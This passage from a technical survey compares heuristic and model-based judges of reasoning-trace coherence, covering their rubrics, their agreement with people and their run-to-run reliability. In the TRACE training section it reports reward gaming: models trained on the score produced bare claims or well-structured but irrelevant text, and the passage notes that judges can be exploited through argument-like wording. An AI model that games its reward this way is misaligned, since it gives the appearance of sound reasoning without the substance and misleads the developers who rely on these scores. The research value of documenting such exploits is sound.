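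C and D contain no contradiction, so both should pass. A trace that contains a correction, such as the version of E that changes 72 to 81, may fail because the formula cannot record that the second figure replaced the first.

Taking the worst pair also makes the score sensitive to length. Three steps form 3 pairs, 30 steps form 435, and 150 steps form 11,175. Suppose the inference model wrongly reports a contradiction in one in a thousand pairs, independently of the others. A flawless trace of three steps then fails 0.3% of the time, one of 30 steps fails 35% of the time, and one of 150 steps almost always fails.

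*Beyond Accuracy* uses the same kind of model to measure implication instead. Its score averages the probabilities that perception implies analysis, analysis implies reasoning, and reasoning implies the answer. Implication is a much stricter requirement, since a useful step usually adds something the previous one did not imply. The highest average for any model on either benchmark was 0.43, and the score's correlation with human ratings was only 0.164.

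### ROSCOE and human labels

To test their scores, Golovneva and colleagues first altered correct solutions by fixed rules, such as repeating a step or changing an arithmetic operation. They measured success with Somers' D, the probability that a score ranks a sound trace above one with an error, minus the probability that it ranks the sound trace lower. Somers' D is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

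Results for the similarity scores ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 on the six altered datasets. The 1.00 came from a dataset altered by duplicating a step, which is about the easiest fault for a similarity score to find. Expert labels on traces that models had written were a harder test.

| Group of scores | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | DROP (questions about a passage) | e-SNLI (implication) | COSMOS (everyday situations) | SemEval (everyday events) |
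|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.45 | −0.21 | 0.52 |
| Contradiction | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Similarity | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

If there are no ties, 0.35 means that the score ranks the sound trace higher in about 67% of pairs, and −0.18 means that it does so in only 41%. On school arithmetic, the more fluent trace was therefore slightly more likely to be the faulty one. These figures also make the scores look better than they are, because each is the strongest result across all the types of error that the experts labelled. The similarity group does best on most of the datasets, but its scores compare the trace with the question and check for repetition. None rewards similarity between neighbouring steps, so this result does not support the averaging formula.

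ROSCOE does have a score for missing steps, the fault in trace C. It compares each step of a reference solution with the closest match in the trace. With trace A as the reference, "96 − 15 = 81" should have no close match in trace C. This method requires a worked solution for every question, and a trace that solves the problem another way may score lower for omitting steps it didn't need.

Golovneva and colleagues also found that cutoffs do not carry over from one dataset to another. For one of their scores, a cutoff of about 0.95 would separate traces with repeated steps from intact ones in a set of science explanations, but it would flag nearly every trace in a set of commonsense explanations, including the intact ones. Anyone using such a score to pass or fail traces therefore has to recalibrate the cutoff for each kind of question.

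### Argument structure

*TRACE* (Yundong Kim and Heyoung Yang, ICML 2026) scores the role each sentence plays in an argument. A classifier with 184 million parameters takes one sentence at a time and assigns it any of eight labels, or none. Six labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, are based on the psychologist John Flavell's theory of how people keep track of their own thinking.

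| Label | Meaning | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a conclusion or answer | 0.662 |
| Data | a given fact or observation | 0.663 |
| Warrant | the reasoning that connects data to a claim | 0.547 |
| Backing | a definition, theorem or principle that supports a warrant | 0.685 |
| Qualifier | an expression of certainty or doubt | 0.821 |
| Rebuttal | a counterargument, exception or alternative | 0.619 |
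| Monitoring | checking progress or noticing an error | 0.675 |
| Evaluation | a judgement of whether the reasoning is correct | 0.654 |

Large language models labelled about 100,000 sentences to train the classifier, and three researchers labelled 400 more to test it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds, averaged 0.666 over the eight labels. The classifier is best at qualifiers, which have obvious signal words such as "probably". It is worst at warrants, which matter more for a coherence score because they carry the inference from evidence to conclusion.

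Kim and Yang argue that the classifier performs almost as well as disagreement among the human labellers allows. The labellers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.672. But kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, so the classifier's F1 score being close to the labellers' kappa is not evidence for this claim.

The first part of the score, called state validity, compares each sentence's labels with ten permitted combinations. Five are single labels (claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation) and five are pairs, such as data with warrant. A sentence's score is the number of labels it shares with the closest combination, divided by the number of labels that appear in either. A sentence labeled only as a claim scores 1, and one labeled as a claim and a qualifier scores 0.5. A sentence labeled only as rebuttal or only as monitoring scores 0, as does one with no label. State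 validity, V, is the average score over all sentences.

The second part, transition coherence, counts good and bad transitions between the labels of neighbouring sentences, after removing unlabelled sentences. Moving from a warrant to a claim is good. Moving from one expression of doubt to another, or back and forth between monitoring and doubt, is bad. Most other transitions are neutral.

C = ((good − bad) / total + 1) / 2

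TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C

Suppose a trace has 5 good transitions, 1 bad one and 4 neutral ones. Then C = (4/10 + 1)/2 = 0.70. If V is 0.60, the score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63.

State validity has 70% of the weight and does not depend on the order of the sentences, because the classifier reads each one alone. Shuffling a trace can change only the remaining 30%. The score also hardly depends on the sentences' content. "96 − 15 = 72 good pens" plays the same role as "96 − 15 = 81 good pens", so traces A and D should score about the same. The formula does not use the question. TRACE therefore measures whether a text is structured like an argument, which is different from whether each step has the information it needs.

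Kim and Yang present two traces as examples of scoring errors. In the first, which scores 0.86, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers a chemistry question about how oxygen reacts in acidic and basic solutions. It wrongly assumes that a higher concentration of protons speeds up the reaction, builds its argument on this and gets the answer wrong. The researchers call this a false positive, but the high score is an error only if TRACE is supposed to predict correct answers. As a measure of coherence, the score is defensible because the argument is orderly.

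The second trace is more troubling because its low score, 0.42, looks like a false rejection. A small open model, GPT-oss-20b, diagnoses a young man who has had psychotic symptoms for six weeks. The trace gives the duration criterion for schizophreniform disorder (one to six months of symptoms), rules out a brief reactive psychosis because there was no stressful event, rules out schizophrenia because six weeks is too short, and reaches the correct answer. Kim and Yang attribute the answer to recall rather than systematic deduction, yet a clinician would also reason here by ruling out alternatives. The sentence about the stressful event gets zero for state validity because its only label is rebuttal. The trace is hesitant and clumsily written, but it contains most of the reasoning it needs.

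The researchers list other reasons why a trace's coherence score may not match the correctness of its answer. A trace with a high score can still reach a wrong answer if the model misreads the question, makes an arithmetic error, relies on outdated knowledge or selects the wrong option at the end. A trace with a low score can still reach the right answer if the model makes a lucky guess, has memorised the answer or doubts its original conclusion but eventually returns to it.

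### Testing the correlation

The main evidence for *TRACE* is a correlation of 0.741 between its score and accuracy. This correlation is over 273 pairs of average score and average accuracy, one pair for each of seven models on each of 39 benchmarks. It shows that models tend to get higher *TRACE* scores on benchmarks where they answer more questions correctly. Token length, perplexity and vocabulary diversity had much weaker correlations with accuracy, between −0.21 and 0.22.

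Question difficulty could explain much of this correlation. Models state facts and conclusions on easy questions but hesitate and check themselves on hard ones, and the formula lowers the score for hesitation. The correlation is also strong within each model, from 0.78 to 0.91, but difficulty could also explain that, because the benchmarks range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science.

Comparing models on the same questions holds difficulty constant. In the published averages for the seven models, the correlation between coherence score and accuracy is about 0.92 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only about 0.32 on the AIME competition exams. Correlations over seven points are very imprecise, but the AIME results show that models with very different accuracy can receive nearly the same score. DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the AIME questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet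 32%, yet their average coherence scores were 0.581 and 0.582.

The choice of formula also probably makes the correlation of 0.741 somewhat too high. Kim and Yang tried every possible set of good and bad transitions among those they considered and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They chose the weight of 0.7 partly for the same reason, and they don't report checking the final formula on a separate set of benchmarks.

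In six subject areas, correct traces scored slightly higher on average than incorrect ones, by between 0.038 (business, economics and law) and 0.071 (natural sciences). How often a correct trace outscores an incorrect one depends on how widely the scores vary. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the correct trace would score higher between 61% and 69% of the time. Part of this advantage could come from question difficulty, since the correct traces tend to belong to the easier questions.

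Kim and Yang also checked how often GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, preferred the response with the higher TRACE score. It did so in 64.37% of comparisons in mathematics, 55.78% in coding and 50.00% in creative writing, where guessing would achieve 50%. The mathematics percentages fit a sample of 87 comparisons, which would mean that TRACE agreed with the judge 56 times and a formula for vocabulary diversity agreed 51 times. GPT-4.1 judged which response was better overall, so even perfect agreement would not show that TRACE measures coherence.

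For training, the score has to distinguish between responses to the same question. GRPO, the method described in the first section, subtracts the group's average reward, so anything that all responses to a question have in common disappears. Write the score of response i to question j as

c_ij = b_j + e_ij

where b_j is the typical score for that question and e_ij is how far the response departs from it. A correlation across benchmarks can come entirely from b_j, while the advantage depends only on e_ij. Suppose four responses to an easy question score 0.72, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.69, and four responses to a hard one score 0.52, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49. The scores separate the easy question from the hard one perfectly. If they are the whole reward, the advantages are +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34 in both groups, and they are worth something only if differences of 0.01 or 0.02 reflect real differences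 in quality.

The correlation data cannot settle this because the 26,320 traces include only one per model per question, so there are no repeated attempts by the same model to compare.

### TRACE in training

Kim and Yang tested the score more directly by using it as a reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the GSM8K training questions, with four responses per question. The reward was

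R = 2a + (0.7V + 0.3C) + (2/π) × arctan(0.2n)

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of sentences. The last term rewards length, with diminishing returns. It is 0.50 for 5 sentences, 0.92 for 40 and 0.97 for 100. TRACE cannot exceed 1 and the length term always stays below 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

| Training reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
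|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

Adding TRACE raised accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points, or about 90 of the 1,319 test questions, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model did not train on, rose by 2 points. That is about 23 questions and could be due to chance.

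Reinforcement learning results can also vary between runs with the same settings, and *TRACE* doesn't report error bars or the number of runs or random seeds for this experiment. If each row is a single run, some of the GSM8K gain could be due to chance. Kim and Yang describe TRACE as better than accuracy-only rewards, but they don't compare it with a model trained on accuracy alone. Their baseline also rewarded length, which may have helped or hurt it.

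The length term matters because accuracy cancels out of the advantage when all four responses in a group are right. Length alone then determines which responses become more likely in the baseline, while TRACE and length determine this together in the full version. If the training questions are about as hard as the test questions, all four responses are right in at least 31% of groups for the base model and at least 51% after training. TRACE may therefore have helped partly by diluting a reward for length. Replacing TRACE with another third term, such as random scores in the same range, would test this.

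In preliminary experiments, Kim and Yang used TRACE as the only reward, without tying it to correct answers. The traces shrank to a single claim followed by minimal evidence, with no hedging. The formula can give a full score to a short trace that shows no working, such as "The shop fills 9 bags. That is correct." If the classifier labels the first sentence a claim and the second an evaluation, both labels are permitted and the only transition is a good one, so V, C and the total score are all 1.

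Adding the length term stopped the collapse, but the model then wrote well-structured text that was factually irrelevant, which the formula does not penalize because it ignores the question. Adding accuracy reduced both problems, though the researchers give no figures, so it is unclear how fully it fixed them. Rewarding accuracy can only discourage exploits that make the answer wrong. When all four responses are correct, a policy can still gain by making its wording more like an argument, and other judges can be exploited in similar ways.

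### What fixed formulas offer

Heuristic scores take little compute. Kim and Yang found that TRACE takes about 2 seconds per trace on a GPU and uses under 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4 seconds and 16 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter judge model. The memory saving matters more than the time saving, since TRACE can also run on a CPU in about 10 seconds per trace. Embedding and grammar scores need similarly small models.

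Heuristic scores are also repeatable. The same text, split into the same steps and scored with the same version of the software, gets the same score. If the average score rises during training, the developer therefore knows that the traces changed, rather than the judge. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, since a formula that marks down every rebuttal will consistently underrate traces that contain valid ones.

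Consistent errors are at least easier to trace to their cause. A developer can learn little from inspecting a cosine of 0.46, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning on their own. A contradiction score is more useful because it identifies the two steps that produced it. TRACE labels and scores every sentence. In the trace about the young man's diagnosis, anyone can find the sentence that ruled out a reactive psychosis, see that it scored zero and look up the rule. Adding rebuttals to the permitted labels would correct that mistake wherever it occurs, and the developer could then rescore the old traces to see what else changes.

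## Model-based coherence judges

Fixed formulas give traces A and D of the pens problem almost the same score because they don't calculate 96 − 15. A language model can do the subtraction and can also detect that the 81 in trace C has no source. Researchers have built several kinds of judges this way, which differ in what the model reads, what it returns and how much training it needs.

### From text to score

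The most flexible judge is an ordinary language model given instructions, which researchers call a critic model or LLM-as-a-judge. The developer writes a prompt containing the question, the trace and a rubric that describes what each score means. The model returns a score, usually in a format that a program can read. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a developer can prompt the model to judge the whole trace, judge a single step given the earlier ones, or locate the first wrong step. A critic needs no training examples of its own, and the developer can have it grade something else by changing the prompt.

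The cost of a model-based judge comes from running it. For *MIRAMIND*, a benchmark of reasoning about mental health, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about $20 on hosted models to write answers and grade traces, but they graded only a 5% sample. Training needs far more grading. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small models on puzzles about what people believe. Their rewards came from simple rules, but a model-based judge would have had to grade 102,400 responses for each model they trained (16 responses to each of 3,200 questions, in two passes through the data).

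A cross-encoder is a smaller judge that takes less compute to run. It is a classifier that reads a premise and a step together. ROSCOE feeds the output of such a model into a formula, but a developer can also use that output directly as the verdict. Most cross-encoders are trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled for implication and contradiction, though Lee and Hockenmaier describe one trained on correct traces that a language model had deliberately damaged. The developer has to choose what goes into the premise, and the choice can determine the verdict. In the last step of trace C, the 81 has no support if the premise is only "12 × 8 = 96 pens", but a reader can derive it if the premise also includes the question, which mentions the 15 faulty pens.

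A process reward model gives every step a number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, called a head, that converts the model's internal state at the end of a step into a score. In the notation of *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of these models' weaknesses, the score of step i is

r_i = PRM(q, s₁, …, s_i)

where q is the question and s₁ to s_i are the steps so far. The model reads from left to right and writes nothing, so one pass over the trace can produce all the scores. A rule then combines them. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so *Reward Under Attack* uses its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the study uses its lowest score. If the three steps of trace D scored 0.97, 0.08 and 0.60, the trace would get 0.60 by the last-step rule and 0.08 by the lowest-score rule.

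Process reward models learn from labelled steps. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) describes two main sources of these labels. People can mark each step by hand, as they did for PRM800K, or software can estimate a step's utility from repeated continuations, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. Sampling is cheaper, but it does not measure coherence. A model that has just written "81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags" will almost always answer 9, so the step that makes trace C incoherent would get nearly full marks.

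A generative verifier writes an analysis of the trace before a small head turns it into a score. Writing out "96 − 15 is 81, not 72" can help the judge catch an error it might miss in a single pass. This takes longer, and a mistaken analysis can lead to a mistaken score. The generative verifiers in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey all judge validity rather than coherence.

A developer can get a similar effect from a critic by asking for the analysis before the score. The instructions used by Lu and colleagues, and by Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, put the score first. Since a language model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot affect the score and may only justify it after the fact.

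### Four coherence rubrics

Kumarage and colleagues generated traces in which a model considers how to answer a harmful request under a set of safety policies. Claude 3 Sonnet graded the coherence of these traces from 1 to 5. The top score is for thoughts that are "entirely logical and consistent throughout", and lower scores are for increasingly serious inconsistencies, so the rubric combines validity with the absence of contradiction. It does not mention the order of the steps or missing premises, although a separate completeness scale covers gaps in the explanation.

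Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade coherence from 0 to 10. A trace scores 0 if it is contradictory, disorganised or scrambled in time, 5 if it has some valid reasoning but is confusing, redundant or lacks a clear flow, and 10 if it is orderly and follows the timeline of the story. Under Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions, order is part of coherence, but redundancy is closer to utility, and agreement with the story is groundedness.

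The prompt also omits the story. It supplies only the question, the correct answer and the trace, so GPT-4.1 had no independent record of the timeline it was supposed to check. In one of the study's examples, Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle after Ava has left the room, and the question is where Emily thinks Ava will look. A trained 3-billion-parameter model correctly answers the basket, but its reasoning includes the false claim that nothing in the story mentions the pumpkin being moved. A judge using the coherence prompt could not detect this error. Lu and colleagues do provide the story for a separate factual alignment score, where the judge could catch it.

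Xiao and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2. A trace scores 2 if the context or earlier parts of the trace clearly support most of its units, 1 if some links are weak or it makes minor leaps, and 0 if many units are disconnected, contradictory or dependent on unsupported leaps. The judge, GPT-5 mini, also divides the trace into units and gives each unit one of six labels: entails, supports, refines, causes, contradicts or irrelevant. Two further scores follow by counting:

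irrelevance rate = irrelevant units / all units

contradiction rate = contradicting units / all units

None of the labels marks a missing premise, so a gap can lower only the overall score, which runs from 0 to 2. A model can also have both a high overall score and a high contradiction rate. Among correct answers from the six models that Xiao and colleagues did not train themselves, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average coherence, 1.99, and the highest contradiction rate, 8.3%, possibly because it raises ideas and then rejects them. Their own model, Mindora, had a contradiction rate of 2.9%, but a version trained without a step that rewrote its examples to remove backtracking had a rate of 7.8%.

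Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, come closest to Lee and Hockenmaier's definition. Their 1-to-5 coherence scale requires a response to introduce its premises before using them. A response scores 1 if its steps are in an unusable order or rely on information it never introduced, and 3 if it is generally easy to follow but has one notable unexplained transition, misplaced step or unresolved tension. Validity, efficiency and completeness have their own scales, but a contradiction can lower both the coherence and validity scores. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

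### The pens problem under each rubric

The table scores traces C, D and E according to the wording of each rubric. These scores are interpretations, and an actual judge might give different ones.

| Rubric | C, subtraction omitted | D, subtraction wrong | E, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarage and colleagues, 1–5 | 4 or 5, since no thoughts conflict | 5 if "logical" means orderly, 3 or less if it includes arithmetic | 5 |
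| Lu and colleagues, 0–10 | about 7, since a step is missing | up to 10, but lower if the correct answer sways the judge | 5 to 9, since redundancy counts |
| Xiao and colleagues, 0–2 | 1, for a minor leap | 2 | 2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 1–5 | 3 or 4, depending on whether the gap is notable | 4 or 5, with a low score for validity | 5, with a possible deduction for efficiency |

When scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, trace C gets 0.5 under Xiao and colleagues' rubric and up to 1.0 under Kumarage and colleagues'. With λ = 0.5, a difference of 0.5 would change the composite reward from the first section by 0.25. Trace D's score depends on how the judge interprets "logical". For trace E, Xiao and colleagues' irrelevance rate could vary more than the main score. If the judge divides the trace into five units and labels both checks irrelevant, the rate is 40%. If it counts them as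 supporting the calculation, the rate is 0%.

Telling the judge whether to check calculations and which steps the intended reader can fill in would remove much of this uncertainty. None of the four coherence scales specifies which steps the reader can fill in.

### Other design choices

A process reward model scores each step before reading the next, so the lowest-score rule still penalizes trace E for the 72 in the version that later corrects it to 81. A judge that reads the whole trace can treat the mistake as resolved, but a single overall score doesn't show the developer where a problem is.

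Judging steps separately can also take a lot of computation. On a trace of 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, a critic that rereads everything up to each new step would process about 340,000 tokens. Storing the critic's computations for text it has already read avoids most of this repetition.

Absolute scores often bunch near the top of the scale. Kumarage and colleagues reported average coherence scores of 4.96 out of 5 for traces from several cooperating agents and 4.93 for traces from a single model. An average of 4.93 means at least 93% of the traces scored 5. If each response in a GRPO group of four independently had a 93% chance of the top score, all four would get it 75% of the time. In those cases, the coherence component would have no effect on their advantages.

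Comparing two traces can reveal smaller differences than scoring each one separately. Kumarage and colleagues also showed pairs of traces to two judge models, in random order because a judge may favour a trace for its position. The judges usually preferred the agents' traces, but their criteria included breadth of safety reasoning and relevance as well as coherence, so the preference doesn't show that those traces were more coherent. Comparing every pair also requires many judgments. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, which means 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

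A reference answer helps a judge spot trace D, but it may also make the judge mark down an orderly trace because its conclusion is wrong. Kumarage and colleagues did not use one because open-ended harmful requests have no single correct response. Jiang and colleagues asked clinicians to prepare criteria for each case, which takes expert time but does not require responses to follow a particular route.

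After grading, Xiao and colleagues checked each trace's answer against the correct one. Their main results give every trace with a wrong answer a score of zero, even on rates where lower is better. This makes wrong answers look free of contradictions and lowers DeepSeek-R1's contradiction rate from 8.3% to 4.1%. The rule also changes which model appears most coherent. Mindora has the highest coherence score in the main results, 1.06, but among correct answers it scores 1.88, behind DeepSeek-R1's 1.99.

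Combining criteria into one score can hide the reason for a low mark. Lu and colleagues average coherence and factual alignment, so a trace that scores 10 for coherence and 2 for factual alignment gets the same result as one that scores 6 on both, even though the first trace is weak only on facts. Kumarage and colleagues use a separate prompt for each quality, which requires more calls to the judge but lets a developer see which quality has changed.

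### Whether a judge for one criterion can measure another

A developer may hope to score coherence with a judge trained to check validity. Lee and Hockenmaier examined published results to see how often judges that do well on one criterion also do well on another.

Groundedness and validity were only weakly related. On REVEAL, a set of reasoning traces for commonsense questions, a cross-encoder judged groundedness accurately but trailed critic models by more than 10 percentage points at judging validity. Cross-encoders learn from labelled sentence pairs, a task close to comparing a claim with a source, whereas checking an inference may require combining several earlier steps.

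Among process reward models built on the same language model, those trained on Monte Carlo estimates of utility were worse at judging validity than those trained on validity labels. Filtering the training examples by both utility and validity produced a strong judge. A judge that is good at choosing traces with correct answers may therefore still be poor at finding invalid steps.

Lee and Hockenmaier were more optimistic about validity and coherence, which they considered very likely to transfer. Their evidence comes from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a test of process reward models and critics with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o introduce particular kinds of error into correct solutions from PRM800K. People checked 10% of the results and judged more than 92% of those changes to be correct and reasonable.

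Lee and Hockenmaier used two of the nine categories: step consistency to represent validity, and prerequisite sensitivity to represent coherence. Step consistency tests whether a judge can find steps that contradict each other. Prerequisite sensitivity tests whether it can find places where a necessary premise, assumption or condition is missing, as in trace C. Neither category directly tests order, the fault in trace B. Researchers who define coherence as the absence of contradiction would measure it with step consistency instead.

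The figures below are on PRMScore, a normalised measure intended to reduce the effect of a judge's bias towards one verdict.

| Judge | Contradictory steps | Missing premises |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| MathShepherd-Mistral-7B | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, as a critic | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| QwQ-Preview-32B, as a critic | 72.3 | 57.8 |
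| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, as a critic | 71.6 | 47.4 |

Across all 14 process reward models, the correlation between scores in the two categories is 0.92, which supports Lee and Hockenmaier's reading. Across the seven open critic models it is only 0.55, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. The clearest exception is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is about as good as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at finding contradictions but 13 points worse at finding missing premises.

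A high correlation also doesn't mean that a judge is equally good at both tasks, since it can arise because stronger models do better at both. The best process reward model for contradictions scores about 14 points below people, and the best one for missing premises scores about 21 points below. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer critics may do better.

The type of training label does not fully explain the differences. MathShepherd-Mistral-7B was trained on Monte Carlo estimates and has the lowest score of the 14 in both categories. But Skywork's model also estimates the chance of success, and it has the highest score for missing premises. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares labelling methods in a more controlled way. Replacing Monte Carlo labels with labels based on how much a step points towards the correct answer raised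 the overall PRMBench score by 21.87%. The largest gains were in soundness, the group that includes step consistency but not prerequisite sensitivity.

Retraining a judge tests transfer more directly than comparing different models does. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a retraining experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 12,000 paired examples.

| Training | Contradictory steps | Missing premises |
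|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4 | 57.7 |
| Paired examples, no curriculum | 68.4 | 59.0 |
| Paired examples, third curriculum round | 67.2 | 61.9 |

Ordinary training on the examples raised the scores for missing premises and contradictions by about a point each. By the third round of a curriculum, which trains the model in stages, the score for missing premises had risen by 4.2 points while the score for contradictions had hardly changed. A model can therefore improve at one task without improving at the other, even though the two skills are correlated across models. The retrained judge is slightly better at finding missing premises than any process reward model that Song and colleagues tested, but it still scores about 20 points below people. A developer who needs a coherence judge should test it directly on missing premises.

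### Heuristic and model-based judges compared

A model that can read a trace can still react to irrelevant features. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 mathematical traces without changing their correctness and scored them with five public judges. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to the position of steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM to added steps. The table lists these weaknesses alongside those of the fixed formulas.

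| | Heuristic judges | Model-based judges |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | wording, sentence roles, similarity, and contradiction between pairs of steps | meaning, arithmetic and, with suitable instructions or training, missing premises |
| Typical misses | false calculations in orderly text, and gaps between steps on the same topic | missing premises; scores may also change with step position or added steps, as *EST-PRM* found |
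| Cost | low, usually a small model or a simple calculation | moderate for a process reward model, and high for a large critic or a long written analysis |
| Repeatability | high with the same software and the same division into steps | high for a fixed classifier or process reward model; a critic's score can vary between runs or when a provider updates the model |
| Ease of inspection | good when the formula identifies a sentence or pair, poor for embeddings | fair when the judge labels steps or writes its analysis first, poor when it returns only a number |

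## How reliable coherence judges are

A judge can be unreliable in four ways. It can score the same trace differently on different runs, disagree with careful human readers, miss real defects, or flag sound traces. A judge can avoid one of these faults and still have others. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from each of 150 worked solutions and asked small models whether the answer followed. Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" for 148 of them. A judge that almost always answers "valid" is repeatable and almost never rejects sound work, but its verdicts carry almost no information. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small models score every response three times, treats identical scores across runs and agreement with human ratings as separate results.

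### Agreement with people

The usual check on a judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 90 of 100 traces and give the same verdict on 86. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22. Each fails ten traces, but only three of those are the same. If each had passed 50 traces instead, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

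Judges can agree very closely with people on simple labels. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two people and a judge model labelled 100 reasoning traces by whether the model mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Kappa was 0.94 between the judge and each person, and 0.96 between the two people. Figures are lower for harder questions. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), judges decided whether one output showed a particular reasoning strategy more clearly than another, and they matched the human labels 82% of the time. Agreement among the three human annotators was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The 82% appears to be raw agreement, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.78.

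Human disagreement limits what such a comparison can show. Suppose half of a set of traces are coherent, and two people each label 90% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Their kappa with each other is 0.64. A perfect judge would have a kappa of only 0.80 with either person, while a judge that copied one person's labels, including the mistakes, would have a kappa of 1 with that person. Even a perfect judge of coherence may have a low kappa with human labels, since the annotators of WorldTree V2 could not agree on which statements an explanation needs.

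People also miss gaps in reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had edited some explanations and left the others intact.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Premise or step omitted | 39.4% |
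| Contradiction added | 69.0% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% |

Subtracting the 15.5% gives J, the measure of informativeness from the first section, which is 0.54 for contradictions and 0.24 for omissions. Confident wording also lowered the odds of reporting an error by nearly 40%. The readers were paid online workers reading quickly, and trained annotators would do better. But a judge that agreed perfectly with such readers would still pass most traces with a missing premise.

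### Repeatability

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its verdict can change from run to run. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Even at 0, up to 5.7% of a judge's votes changed between runs in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), partly because servers process requests in batches and can run different low-level code for different batches.

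In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge which of two good responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. At that rate, two single runs would disagree about 24% of the time. The median task had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge eight tasks exceeded 20%. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses and randomised their order, so some of the changes may reflect order rather than chance, and clearer differences in quality would give steadier verdicts. However, the responses compared within a training group are often closely matched too.

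Newer models are somewhat more reliable judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found Qwen 3 more consistent than Llama 3.1, but the newer, larger judges still often fell short of the usual standards for reliability.

An average over many traces can be stable even when the individual scores are not. *ListQA* (2026) had one judge score 9,045 answers to factual questions five times for each of three models. A model's average score moved by at most 0.0017 between runs, yet 10 to 14% of the answers did not get the same score every time. Comparisons between models rely on the average, but reinforcement learning uses the individual scores.

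Variation between runs matters more when the traces are similar in quality. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the solutions rather than from chance, was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five. One model's responses to the same question can easily have true scores only half as spread out as these solutions did. With the same variation between runs, the single-run correlation would then be 0.43.

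*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from three leading models and had mathematics experts label all 1,860 steps. A step counts as sound only if it is correct and sufficiently supported, so the labels cover validity and much of coherence. When *Reasoning Jury* ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on these solutions three times, the model's J ranged only from 0.46 to 0.48, and it caught 52 to 55% of the wrong steps each time. But the published figures imply that only about 35% of the wrong steps were caught in all three runs, while about 26% were caught in none and the rest in one or two. The J of another open model, qwen3.6-27b, varied more, at 0.40, 0.36 and 0.27.

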